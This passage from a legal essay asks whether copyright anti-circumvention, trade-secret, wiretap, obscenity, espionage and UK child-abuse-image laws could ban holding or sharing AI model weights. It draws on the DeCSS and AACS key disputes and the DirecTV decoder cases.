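| 4–23 November | Film industry lawyers send 66 letters demanding its removal, and about 25 sites come down |
| 27 December | DVD CCA sues, having found at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries that had carried or linked to DeCSS, of which about 93 still did |

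Secrecy mattered both when Bunner posted DeCSS and at the time of the injunction. If CSS was already public when he posted the program, he had disclosed no secret and done nothing wrong under this law. If it became public later, but before the injunction, he might have done wrong, but an order against disclosure could no longer protect the secret. DVD CCA failed on both points. It had no evidence of when Bunner first posted the program, and none of the 66 letters was addressed to him. The court found that by the time DVD CCA sued, the technology was available to "those persons most interested in obtaining it".

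DVD CCA argued that Bunner's knowledge of the program's origin should be enough to make him liable, however many other people had it. The judges replied that when a leak becomes famous, almost everyone who has seen the information has also heard that someone obtained it improperly, so DVD CCA's theory could make any member of the public who passed it on liable. The judges also found only "very thin circumstantial evidence" about how Johansen had obtained the secrets and whether a valid contract bound him.

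The California Court of Appeal said that a trade secret can survive a posting that is obscure, brief or otherwise limited, so long as competitors and others who could profit from it do not generally learn it. The original thief can still owe damages after everyone else is free to copy the secret. The court called the behavior of people who spread DeCSS unethical, said it probably broke other laws, and worried that an anonymous or penniless person could destroy a valuable secret and leave nobody to sue. It still reversed the injunction as an unlawful prior restraint, but stressed that it was ruling on a limited record and not finally deciding the merits.

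If someone stole the weights of a closed model, a trade-secret injunction could therefore help the developer only briefly, while few people had the file. A court could order those people not to pass it on. Once most people who wanted a copy had one, the developer would still have a claim against the thief but probably not against strangers who reposted the file. Trade-secret law offers even less against people who hold an open-weight model, because its developer published the weights.

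A ban on possessing a file because it is dangerous would not depend on the file being secret, so wide copying would not defeat it in the same way. The government would still have to explain what the ban could achieve once many people had the file.

### How one key opened every disc

After DeCSS, the film industry could not repair the encryption on DVDs. *AACS Diggs a hole* (Healey, 2007), a post on a *Los Angeles Times* blog, explained that the designers of AACS wanted to be able to replace any part that somebody broke. AACS uses three kinds of key. Each player holds secret device keys, from which it calculates processing keys. A processing key unlocks the title key stored on the disc, and the title key decrypts the film.

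According to the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, an AACS device key opens any disc that the player can play, but a title key opens only one film. Until February 2007 attackers had published only title keys, so somebody had to extract a new one for each film. Then a member of the Doom9 web forum, writing as Arnezami, extracted a processing key that worked on every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market.

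The cryptographer Hal Finney explained why in Finney (2007), in *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'*. AACS arranges its players as the end points of a branching tree with room for 2³¹ of them, about 2.1 billion. The idea is easier to see in a tree with only four places. Players A, B and C fill three, and the fourth, D, is empty. There is a key for each place and one for each pair, AB and CD. A player can work out every key except its own and that of the pair it belongs to:

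| Player | Keys it can work out |
|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, CD |
| B | A, C, D, CD |
| C | A, B, D, AB |

All three players can work out D, so the manufacturer locks the first discs with D. AACS began the same way, with its designers leaving one place in the tree empty and using the key for that place on every early disc. This was the key Arnezami found.

Suppose somebody extracts the secrets from player C. The manufacturer then locks new discs with the key CD, which players A and B can calculate but C cannot. CD cannot be calculated from D, because the calculation runs only from a pair to its members. The old discs are still locked with D, so the leaked key will always open them.

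In the real system, decrypting a disc with the processing key also requires a suitable program and a number called the Volume ID, which differs from film to film and is hard to read from the disc. People had published lists of Volume IDs online, but Finney concluded that most ordinary users could not decrypt a disc with the processing key alone.

### What the letters claimed

In April 2007 lawyers for the AACS licensing body began writing to companies whose sites displayed the key. Their letter to Google, which appears in Blogs.Harvard's *AACS starts sending take down notices over Processing Key*, concerned four pages on Google's blogging service. One of the web addresses contained the first thirteen of the key's sixteen bytes, so the letter included most of the key.

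The letter accused Google of trafficking under sections 1201(a)(2) and 1201(b)(1). It demanded that Google remove the pages and any direct links to the key, and never post a tool for circumventing AACS again. It gave Google a week to confirm that it had complied. The letter did not ask anyone to delete a private copy.

A key decrypts nothing by itself, so the claim depended on the words "component, or part thereof" in section 1201's list of forbidden tools. Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer at EFF, the digital rights group that had defended Corley, expected the licensing body to argue that the key was a component of a technology for circumventing AACS. He took no view on whether a court would agree.

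A good practical argument supports that reading. DeCSS worked because it incorporated a player key. If the law covered complete programs but not their parts, one website could post the program without a key, another could post the key, and neither would be liable. *AACS vows to fight bloggers over number*, a post on the technology law blog TechnoLlama, called a working key a very important element of a circumvention device and said that people who posted it could be breaking the law.

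But the component must itself meet one of the three tests of design, use and marketing, and the key does not clearly meet the first two. The makers of AACS designed the key so that licensed players could show films, which is a commercially significant use. A commenter on Freedom to Tinker objected that if the key is a circumvention device, "then my front door key is a lock pick". The licensing body could answer that Arnezami had "produced" the key in the relevant sense by extracting it, and that a copy on a blog was no use to a licensed player, which already had what it needed. The marketing test would be easier to meet if somebody posted the key with instructions for copying films. A newspaper that printed the key to explain the dispute would have a much better defense.

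The DMCA protects hosting companies from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they remove material after receiving a proper notice. Von Lohmann warned that this protection might not cover posts of the key, because several courts had suggested that trafficking in circumvention tools is a separate wrong from infringement. A website might therefore owe damages even if it took the key down promptly.

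### Digg and the reposting

The key had been online since February, but few people outside specialist forums had noticed. That changed when news of the letters reached Digg, a site where users voted on which stories appeared on the front page. Digg had 25 employees and, by its own count, 16 million readers a month. It removed posts about the key on its lawyers' advice and explained the decision on the afternoon of 1 May.

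Users responded by filling Digg's front page with stories that contained or mentioned the key. At nine that evening Digg gave in. The Tech's *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007) quotes Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, promising to stop deleting the posts and adding that if Digg lost, "at least we died trying". Digg's chief executive, Jay Adelson, said the company was disregarding its lawyers. A musician's song with the key as its lyrics was played more than 45,000 times on YouTube. By the end of the week a Google search found the key on almost 700,000 pages, according to a BBC report quoted in Boing Boing's *AACS vows to fight people who publish the key* (2007).

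Michael Ayers, chairman of the AACS business group, told the BBC that "a line is crossed" when people distribute keys and circumvention tools, but admitted that tracing everyone who had would take a lot of resources. The statute allows damages of at least $200 for each offer, so if each of those pages had counted as a separate offer, the minimum would have been about $140 million, mostly owed by people who could not have paid much of it. Richard Neff, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in *Studios Face Tough Battle Protecting Hi-Def DVDs* (2007), called it "a violation without a satisfying remedy" and advised the industry to change the key instead.

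Ayers gave Healey two reasons for sending the letters even though the industry was about to disable the compromised players. The group wanted to limit copying until then, and to show that it would defend AACS. Finney suspected that the real aim was to discourage people from publishing the next key. A processing key does not identify the player it came from, so if somebody published one without saying how they had found it, the licensing body might not know which player to disable.

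The letters did not stop the key from spreading, and the earlier campaign against DeCSS had not stopped that program either. The 66 letters sent in November 1999 got about 25 sites taken down, but a search for DeCSS still returned more than 100,000 results when Elfving issued his injunction. Eaton-Salners reports that the figure was over 225,000 by March 2004. These are counts of pages that mention DeCSS, and many would not have offered it for download. Nobody measured how many people held a private copy.

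Takedowns do sometimes work. These two cases became famous because the takedowns failed, while a letter that gets an obscure file removed attracts no press coverage. Ayers said that several of the parties he had dealt with had cooperated. People named in a court order may also comply, as Corley did when he removed DeCSS from his site. But the legal threats did not reduce the public supply of something that thousands of people wanted to copy, partly because the threats gave people a new reason to copy it.

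### How long the replacement lasted

Changing the keys was more effective, but only briefly. AACS LA, the licensing body, announced that it had expired the keys of the compromised software players and that their owners could get new ones through an online update. The first discs to block the old keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007, three months after the leak. Part of the delay came from AACS LA's contracts, which entitled player manufacturers to ninety days' notice.

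Customers who had obtained early copies of the new discs confirmed that the old keys did not work on them. But on 17 May, before the official release, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying software, AnyDVD, to handle the new discs. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the industry had finished replacing the old keys. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) pointed out that an attacker could repeat this indefinitely by collecting several keys and releasing them one at a time, while the industry would need weeks or months to replace each one.

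Even this limited remedy has no equivalent for weights, because a copied weight file does not depend on any system the developer still controls.

### Later lawsuits over keys

The 2007 dispute produced no ruling on whether posting the key was illegal. *Has Digg Dug a Legal Hole for Itself?* (2007) noted within days that Digg's change of course had settled nothing, and no later judgment resolved the question. The dispute is an example of tactics but not a legal precedent, so it cannot support a claim that a court has declared a number illegal or its publication lawful.

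*Sony Computer Entertainment America v. Hotz* came closer to settling whether a key alone is a "component". In January 2011 George Hotz published a root key for the PlayStation 3, which people could use to run unapproved software on the console, and Sony sued him in federal court in California under section 1201 and other laws. A temporary restraining order barred him from distributing circumvention tools, including keys. It also required him to hand over the computers and storage devices that held them, which went further than anything Kaplan had required of Corley. But this was an emergency order, made before any trial. The two sides settled that spring, and Hotz agreed to a permanent injunction, so the court never finally decided the question.

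In 2014 the AACS licensing body sued the makers of DVDFab, a program for copying discs, in federal court in New York. The defendants did not appear in court to contest its first request, for a preliminary injunction, and the judge granted it in March. DVDFab was a complete copying program, like DeCSS, so the court did not have to decide whether posting only a sixteen-byte key counts as trafficking.

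## What the law says about merely holding a tool or a file

The DeCSS and AACS disputes were both about sharing. Kaplan left Corley free to keep his own copy of DeCSS, and the AACS letters contained no demand to delete private copies of the key. Other laws do punish possession, though most require prosecutors to prove something more, such as intent to defraud or knowledge that the thing was stolen.

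| Law | Thing held | When holding it is an offence | Harm behind the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 1201 | Circumvention tool | Never for holding alone | Unauthorized access to copyrighted works |
| EU Directive 2001/29 | Circumvention tool | When the purpose is commercial (each country sets the penalty) | Infringement of copyright |
| US wiretap law, 18 U.S.C. 2512 | Device for secret interception | When the holder knows, or has reason to know, what it is mainly useful for | Eavesdropping and theft of signals |
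| US access-device law, 18 U.S.C. 1029 | Card numbers, passwords and similar codes | When the holder has fifteen or more and intends to defraud | Fraud |
| US laws on child sexual abuse images | Images of real children | When the holder knows what they are | Abuse of the children shown |
| US trade-secret law, 18 U.S.C. 1831 and 1832 | Stolen trade secret | When the holder knows it is stolen and means to benefit a foreign government, or someone other than the owner | Loss to the owner, or gain to a foreign state |
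| US Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. 793(e) | National defence information | When an unauthorized holder willfully keeps it | Injury to national security |
| US Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons data | Never for holding alone, but acquiring it in order to harm the US is a crime | Spread of nuclear weapons |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | AI model made to create child sexual abuse images | Unless the holder proves a defence | Abuse, blackmail and grooming of children |

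### The verb missing from section 1201

The U.S. Copyright Office's explanatory slides, *Section 1201 of Title 17 of the United States Code*, summarize the section as a ban on "two types of activities", circumvention and trafficking. The trafficking rules cover acts such as manufacturing or providing a tool, but do not mention possessing, buying or receiving one. A person who wrote the AACS key in a notebook in 2007 and did nothing else with it did not violate section 1201, despite the popular claim that holding the key was illegal.

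A plaintiff who argued that section 1201 covers mere possession would have to stretch one of the listed verbs. "Traffic" looks the most promising, because section 1201 does not define it. Section 1101, a neighbouring provision on bootleg concert recordings, used to define it broadly. According to the notes to the US Code on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site, that definition included "make or obtain control of with intent to transport, transfer, or dispose of". Congress replaced it in 2006, and the current text on GovInfo uses the definition in the criminal law on counterfeit goods, which expressly includes possessing goods with intent to transfer them for gain.

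Congress did not apply either definition to section 1201. Even if a court borrowed one, trafficking would cover only people who meant to pass the tool on, such as a dealer with a box of unsold decoders, and not someone who kept a decoder at home for private use.

The ban on "manufacture" is a more serious risk for private individuals. The exceptions for reverse engineering and encryption research let people "develop and employ" circumvention tools for their own work. Congress wrote these as exceptions to the trafficking rules, and it would hardly have needed them if making a tool for private use were already lawful. Someone who writes a decryption program and never shows it to anyone may therefore violate the statute by writing it. Deleting the program the next day would not undo the violation, and a friend who received a copy would not violate the statute by keeping it.

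Downloading a tool is harder to classify. A plaintiff could argue that every download manufactures a new copy, or that a download from a foreign server imports one. Because people normally get a file by copying it, either reading would come close to banning possession, even though section 1201 doesn't list possession. Congress explicitly limited what people may keep elsewhere in the section. A library may bypass an access control to decide whether to buy a work, but it may not retain that copy "longer than necessary". The section sets no similar limit on keeping tools.

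If a weight file counted as a circumvention tool, a person who downloaded it and left it on a drive would probably not violate section 1201. The developer who trained the model might violate it by manufacturing the tool, and so might a user who fine-tuned the model (trained it further, altering the weights) to break digital locks.

### When a court can take a copy away

Section 1203 gives judges some power over copies that people hold, but only in a lawsuit over an act other than possession. A court can order destruction at the end of the case. Under the text published by the U.S. Copyright Office, it may also impound a device or product while the case is pending if the item is in the alleged violator's custody or control and the court has reasonable cause to believe it was involved in a violation.

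Someone who posted a forbidden file could thus lose the copy on their own computer, even before trial. The impounding power does not cover strangers who downloaded the file, unless they broke the law themselves. Section 1201 covers technologies and components, but the impounding power mentions only a "device or product". A defendant could argue that a bare file is neither, although a judge could avoid that problem by impounding the computer that stores it.

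Criminal liability under section 1204 is narrower still, since it requires a willful violation for gain. The section also exempts nonprofit libraries, archives, educational institutions and public broadcasters. The maximum sentence is five years for a first offence and ten for a repeat offence. Prosecutors must bring a case within five years.

The requirement of gain protects fewer people than it seems to, because copyright law defines financial gain to include receiving anything of value, even another copyrighted work. People who swap files may therefore satisfy it. A hobbyist who posts weights and gets nothing in return would not. A company that gives its weights away to attract customers for a paid service might be seeking commercial advantage. In each case, the prosecutor would first have to prove circumvention or trafficking.

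### The European rule on commercial possession

European Union law covers possession of circumvention devices, but only "possession for commercial purposes". Article 6(2) of the 2001 copyright directive, Directive 2001/29, requires member states to provide legal protection against such possession and against the manufacture, import, distribution, sale, rental and advertising of the devices. The article applies only to devices that meet one of three tests, which resemble the American tests of design, use and marketing.

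The directive leaves the penalties to each country, and its preamble says that countries may ban private possession. In 2003 Britain, then a member state, made it a crime to possess a circumvention device in the course of a business, with a maximum sentence of two years. It chose not to ban private possession.

A rule like this would make it illegal for a company to store a forbidden weight file in order to sell access to the model, but not for a student to keep the same file out of curiosity. Limiting the ban to commercial possession makes it easier to enforce, because officials can investigate a company's premises, accounts and staff. The rule would do little about terrorists or hobbyists, who don't hold the file for business. The directive also covers only tools that defeat locks on protected works, so it does not cover a model that is dangerous for some other reason.

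### Television decoders: a crime without a lawsuit

The EU applied the same commercial limit to pay-television decoders in 1998. US federal law is stricter. Under 18 U.S.C. 2512(1)(b), part of the wiretap law, it is a crime to intentionally possess a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The holder must know, or have reason to know, both that the device fits this description and that it or one of its components has travelled or will travel by mail or across state or national borders. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and prosecutors need not prove that anyone used the device.

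DirecTV, a satellite broadcaster, tried to use this crime as the basis for private lawsuits. It encrypted its programmes, and pirates sold equipment that let people decrypt them without paying. DirecTV obtained the records of a Californian mailing company, found the names of people who had received such equipment, and sued them. By 2004, about 1,800 of its complaints pending in Florida's federal courts alone included claims under section 2512.

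One defendant, Mike Treworgy, had bought a "Pocket Pal Programmer" and an upgrade chip, according to the records. DirecTV accused him of using the devices and, separately, of possessing them. The trial court dismissed the possession claim, and the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, agreed. Judge William Pryor noted in the court's opinion, *DIRECTV, Inc. v. Treworgy* (2004), that no other appeals court had yet addressed the issue and that trial judges were divided.

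The court decided the case mainly on the grammar of the wiretap law. Under that law, anyone whose communication is unlawfully "intercepted, disclosed, or intentionally used" can sue whoever "engaged in that violation". DirecTV read "that violation" as any breach of the wiretap law, including possession, which would have let a broadcaster whose signals somebody had stolen sue anyone who held a decoder. Pryor replied that the phrase refers to the interception, disclosure or use mentioned earlier in the same sentence.

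He also pointed to the law's history. An earlier version allowed suits only against people who intercepted, disclosed or used a communication, or procured someone else to do so. In *Flowers v. Tandy Corp.* (1985), another appeals court held that under that version a woman could not sue the company that sold a wiretapping device to her former husband. Congress rewrote the provision in 1986, but Pryor found that the change simplified the wording without exposing more people to lawsuits.

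Pryor also wrote that DirecTV's reading of the law might be unconstitutional. Federal courts may hear a case only if the plaintiff shows an actual or threatened injury caused by the defendant, and Pryor wrote that possession alone caused DirecTV only "conjectural or hypothetical harm". He gave this as a reason to prefer the plainer reading and did not decide the constitutional question. DirecTV also argued that private suits would help enforce the law. Pryor answered that only Congress can create a right to sue, however useful that right might be.

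Congress could make it a crime to hold a particular weight file, since the government does not have to show that a defendant has injured anyone in particular. The Constitution does require private plaintiffs in federal court to show an injury. If Congress also let private citizens sue people who held the file, they would struggle to show that a copy on a stranger's drive had harmed them. A developer whose weights had been stolen would have a stronger claim, because it could point to the loss of a secret.

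### How much a purchase proves

A year later the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered what possession proves about use. DirecTV had evidence that Marc Robson, a computer consultant, had bought an "unlooper" for $249, a device that DirecTV said could repair access cards it had remotely disabled. DirecTV also claimed he had written on a piracy website that he was "putting together an emulator", a circuit board that takes the place of an access card. Robson denied writing the message or having an emulator. He said he had bought the unlooper to learn about smart cards for his job and had thrown it away when he could not get it to work.

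Writing for the court in *DIRECTV Inc. v. Robson*, Higginbotham (2005) held that this evidence was not enough for a jury to find that Robson had intercepted anything. An emulator works only with a computer, special software, a card reader, an access card, a receiver and a dish, and DirecTV had not shown that Robson owned the dish, the receiver or the card. Higginbotham admitted that the impulse to infer use from purchase ("why else would he buy them?") is powerful, but reasoned that courts that gave in to it would in effect create a civil action for possession, which Congress had left out.

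Other judges had been more willing to draw the inference. One allowed it for a buyer of 200 devices, who was presumably supplying other people. In another case the defendant owned all the equipment, admitted trying to get free programmes, and had repeatedly suspended and restarted his subscription. Higginbotham did not say exactly how much extra evidence a plaintiff needs.

DirecTV did better with its claim under 47 U.S.C. 605(e)(4), a communications law that applies to anyone who "manufactures, assembles, modifies, imports, exports, sells, or distributes" a device, knowing or having reason to know that it mainly helps people decrypt satellite programmes without permission. The trial judge had held that this law covered manufacturers and sellers but not individual users. Higginbotham disagreed, because the law applies to "any person" and Congress had added "assembles" and "modifies" in 1988.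 DirecTV did not have to prove interception for this claim. Higginbotham sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether putting a chip into an emulator counts as assembling it and altering an access card as modifying it.

People who work with weight files often fine-tune the model on their own examples or quantize it, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on a smaller computer. A law that punished "modifying" a listed model could reach them in their own homes, even if it never used the word "possess", but it would not cover somebody who only stored the original file. *Robson* also suggests that if a law punished running a model but not holding it, investigators would look for suitable hardware and a record of outputs, because a weight file alone would be weak evidence and these would make it much stronger.

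The wiretap offence would be hard to adapt to the most capable AI models. A decoder has one main use, so a court can ask what its design makes it "primarily useful" for. A general-purpose language model may help one user write a letter and another attack a computer network. A ban limited to models primarily useful for crime would miss most of the models that worry governments, while a ban on every model that could assist a serious crime would catch many people who hold them for ordinary reasons.

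### Films at home and images of abuse

The First Amendment applies more directly when a state punishes someone for holding a book or a film than when it punishes them for holding a tool such as a decoder. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of film in a desk drawer. They watched the films, judged them obscene and arrested him. Georgia convicted him of knowingly possessing obscene matter. The First Amendment does not protect selling or distributing such material.

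The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a state has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house", what he may read or watch. Georgia argued that obscene films might lead to sexual violence. Marshall answered that a state could no more ban them for this reason than it could ban chemistry books because readers might distil illegal spirits. Georgia also said it needed the possession ban because distribution is hard to prove. Marshall replied that this difficulty did not justify infringing the individual's rights.

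The chemistry-book comparison would help someone who keeps a model to read its answers, but a footnote in the same opinion limits its value. Marshall wrote there that governments may still punish possession of narcotics, firearms and stolen goods. He gave no opinion on bans on other kinds of printed or recorded material, and mentioned defence secrets as a case where there might be compelling reasons for a ban. A government lawyer would argue that dangerous weights are more like a firearm or a military secret than a chemistry book.

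In the early 1970s the Supreme Court confined *Stanley* to the home, holding that people have no right to send obscene films through the mail or to import them even for private use. A right to keep a weight file would therefore not automatically include a right to download it from another country.

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court allowed a possession ban. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of a boy in Clyde Osborne's home. Justice Byron White, writing for a majority of six, distinguished *Stanley* on the ground that Georgia had been worried about the effect of the films on Stanley's own mind, while Ohio wanted to protect the children in the pictures. He reasoned that possession harmed children because buyers create a market that encourages further abuse, each picture is a permanent record of the abuse, and abusers show such pictures to other children to persuade them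 to take part. He added that the state could not suppress the trade by pursuing only producers and sellers, since it had gone underground.

The Court upheld the Ohio law but overturned Osborne's conviction because the trial judge had not told the jury about every element of the offence. The law required at least recklessness, meaning that a holder had to disregard a known risk about what the material was. Federal law requires knowledge, and it gives a defence to people who have fewer than three images, promptly destroy them or report them to the police, and let nobody else see them in the meantime.

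The reasoning in *Osborne* depends partly on how the images were made. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic computer-generated images that involved no real child. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss one charge against a man accused of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children at home. The charges of producing and distributing them remained, and the government appealed the dismissal.

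*Osborne* most clearly supports a ban on possessing model weights when the file itself records a wrong or when demand for it causes one. A model fine-tuned on photographs of a particular victim might qualify. Training weights that could help someone design a pathogen need not have injured anyone, and the feared harm lies in what a user might do later, so the government would need other grounds for banning their possession.

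### Stolen secrets and card numbers

Under 18 U.S.C. 1029(a)(3), it is a crime in the United States to possess fifteen or more counterfeit or unauthorized "access devices" with intent to defraud. The term includes account numbers, personal identification numbers and other codes that people can use to obtain money, goods or services, so some numbers are already illegal to hold in a limited sense. A bank investigator can lawfully hold the same list of card numbers that a fraudster cannot. The statute avoids Felten's objection about banning integers because it punishes possession only when the holder intends to defraud.

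The trade-secret offences in 18 U.S.C. 1831 and 1832, which Congress created in 1996, also punish possession. Both cover a person who "receives, buys, or possesses" a trade secret knowing that it was stolen or obtained without authorization. The definition of a trade secret includes formulas, programs and codes, so it can readily cover a closed model's weights if they meet much the same tests of secrecy and value as under California law.

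The two offences differ in the intent they require. Section 1831, on economic espionage, requires that the holder intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government or its agent, and the maximum sentence is fifteen years. Section 1832, on ordinary commercial theft, requires that the holder intend to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intend or know that this will injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years.

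A rival company that knowingly kept stolen weights to build a product would fit section 1832 closely. A safety researcher who kept a leaked copy only to study it might not, because nobody would gain economically. Neither offence would cover people who hold an open-weight model, because its weights are not secret. The laws protect owners, and they apply equally to harmless and dangerous models.

The case of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, shows why prosecutors need these special laws. In 2009 he uploaded source code from the bank's high-speed trading system to a server in Germany before leaving for a competitor. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012) the Second Circuit reversed his convictions. It held that the code was not "goods" under the federal stolen property law, because he had taken nothing physical and the bank still had its copy. It also held that section 1832 did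 not apply, because the bank kept the system for its own use and had no plan to sell it.

Congress amended section 1832 within the year. It now covers secrets related to a product or service "used in or intended for use in" interstate or foreign commerce. The change matters for AI companies, which may use a model internally before releasing it or without ever releasing it.

Civil law is again narrower than criminal law. Since 2016 the owner of a trade secret has been able to sue in federal court over its wrongful acquisition, disclosure or use, but the statute does not list continued possession as a separate wrong. In extraordinary circumstances a judge may order property seized without first notifying the person holding it, to stop the secret from spreading. For weights that only one or two people have copied, seizure could be more useful than a prosecution that takes years.

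### Defence information and nuclear data

The Espionage Act, at 18 U.S.C. 793(e), comes closest to a plain ban on keeping information. It applies to anyone with "unauthorized possession" of material relating to the national defence who willfully retains it and fails to deliver it to the official entitled to receive it. Prosecutors need not show that the holder meant to give the material to anyone. If the charge concerns information not held in a document or other object, the holder must also have reason to believe that the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is ten years.

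The statute does not mention classification, but courts have generally required that the government keep the information closely held. The statute's list of objects includes a "model", next to blueprints, plans and maps. The word long predates machine learning and means a physical model, so it gives no special support to a prosecution over AI. A weight file would more naturally count as information.

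The provision could apply to weights that a defence agency trained on secret data and an employee took home. It is hard to apply to a private company's model, even a very capable one. The company is authorized to possess its own work, and a customer who lawfully downloaded the weights has no official to return them to. Before applying the provision, the government would need some legal basis for treating the weights as its secret.

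The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the material for them, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The government reads the Act as covering such information as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from public sources. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

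The main offences in the Atomic Energy Act cover disclosing or acquiring nuclear secrets, though people sometimes cite the Act as a ban on possessing them. It is a crime for anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", to disclose it with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe the data will be used that way. It is also a crime to acquire the data with such an intent. Both offences can carry a life sentence when the intent is present. Someone who merely has the data commits neither. The Act is stricter about physical things. Nobody may possess plutonium or enriched uranium without authorization, and private citizens may not possess an atomic weapon at all.

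The disclosure and acquisition offences cover any document or information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. A prosecutor could argue that a weight file incorporates a secret weapon design if a user can get the model to produce it. The argument would be new, and difficult in practice because inspecting the weights would not easily show whether the training text contained the secret or the model worked it out. In any case, the holder would lack the required intent unless they knew or suspected what the model could do.

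### A British offence aimed at models

Unlike these laws, the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains an offence written with AI models in mind. Section 72 makes it a crime in England and Wales to possess, make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", where CSA stands for child sexual abuse. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

A CSA image-generator is a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". The word "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. A weight file is information in electronic form, so the definition covers it without mentioning AI or weights. The word "facilitating" probably also covers small add-on files that hold only changes to a general model's weights and produce no images until a user combines them with the full model.

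The images include indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs" of children. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, certain drawings and other non-photographic images also count. The images need not involve a real child, so the British definition covers models whose output *Ashcroft* might protect in the United States.

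Under the Act, prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused knew the thing was a CSA image-generator. The accused has a defence if they prove that they did not know this and had no cause to suspect it. A second defence protects people who received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The Act is harsher in this respect than the American offences on stolen secrets, which require the prosecution to prove what the holder knew. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

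The law also provides defences for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. It protects internet companies when they merely transmit data. A company that stores files for its users commits no offence if it did not know what a file was when it received it and removes it promptly on finding out. That rule would matter to any website that hosts models uploaded by its users.

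The offence has no general defence for researchers or journalists. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does include one in its new Scottish offence of possessing written guidance on creating such images, where the accused may prove a "legitimate reason". For image generators, ministers can instead authorize particular testers by regulation. According to a government memorandum on the UK Parliament website, developers need continuous testing to tell when their safeguards fail. Until ministers make those regulations, anyone who wants to examine a suspect model must rely on the defence for preventing or investigating crime.

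According to the Home Office factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders train ordinary image models on abuse photographs or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. Offenders use the images to groom and blackmail children, and the volume of realistic fakes can make it harder for police to identify real victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It was already a crime in Britain to possess the images, but not the models.

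This evidence is more specific than anything the film studios offered against DeCSS, because it identifies models built for abuse and, in many cases, the children they depict. It would not support a ban on weights in general, and the Home Office does not claim that it would. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimize models for abuse.

The factsheet is not law, and the statute does not say whose purpose counts when several people have developed or modified a thing. A developer might build a general image model, a second person might fine-tune it on legal pornography, and a third might use it to create abuse images. The third person commits a crime by making the images, but whether the file is "adapted for use" in making them depends on how a court views the second person's work.

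Parliament dealt with this problem in another part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 99 concerns generators of fake intimate images of people, such as "nudify" apps. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. The section also protects defendants who took all reasonable steps to prevent the creation of images without the consent of the person shown. It punishes making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply a generator, with a maximum sentence of three years, but does not make possessing one an offence.

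Section 99 took effect on 29 June 2026, but the possession offence in section 72 did not. The Act had received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces. In August the official online text still marked section 72 as prospective, with no starting date. Powell's *MOJ circular*, a notice for child-protection workers, reports that a Ministry of Justice circular in November announced that several other offences in the Act were in force. The notice does not mention section 72.

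Once the offence is in force, a person who has a copy of a popular image model that somebody fine-tuned on abuse images will face up to five years in prison unless one of the defences applies. Keeping the original version will not be an offence, even though the two files could be nearly identical and a criminal could adapt the original.

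## Whether the anti-circumvention statute reaches a weight file

Section 1201 punishes acts rather than possession, so it can affect only people who make, share or unlock a weight file. How it applies depends on whether the weights are a tool for breaking digital locks or the work that a lock protects. In the second case, somebody could also post the key. A weight file might also contain unlawful copies of the books, songs or pictures in its training data, but ordinary copyright law covers that question.

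| Part the weights play | Does section 1201 apply? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| General model that can write decryption code | No, unless somebody markets it for that | The purpose of the model |
| Model trained only to break locks | Probably, to anyone who makes or shares it | The purpose of the model |
| Encrypted weights that an outsider decrypts | Probably not | Whether copyright protects weights |
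| Key to encrypted weights | Probably not | Whether copyright protects weights, and how people use the key |
| Weights that contain copies of training works | No, but ordinary copyright law may | Whether users can recover the works from the model |

### A model as the tool

A weight file could count as a technology or a component under section 1201 even though it needs other software to run, because the statute covers parts as well as complete products. A plaintiff would also have to show that the file was primarily designed or produced for circumvention, has only limited commercially significant use apart from circumvention, or is marketed for use in circumvention.

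A general-purpose language model does not meet the statute's first two tests, which cover tools designed primarily for circumvention and tools with only limited commercial use beyond it. Developers build these models to answer questions, write text and program, and customers pay for those uses. A model that programs well can also write a DVD decryption program, because the method has been public since 1999, but that is not its primary purpose or its only significant commercial use.

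A much greater ability to break codes would not change this, because liability under section 1201(a)(2) depends on what somebody "primarily designed or produced" the technology to do. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If ability alone made a model a circumvention tool, both companies might have broken the law by training theirs.

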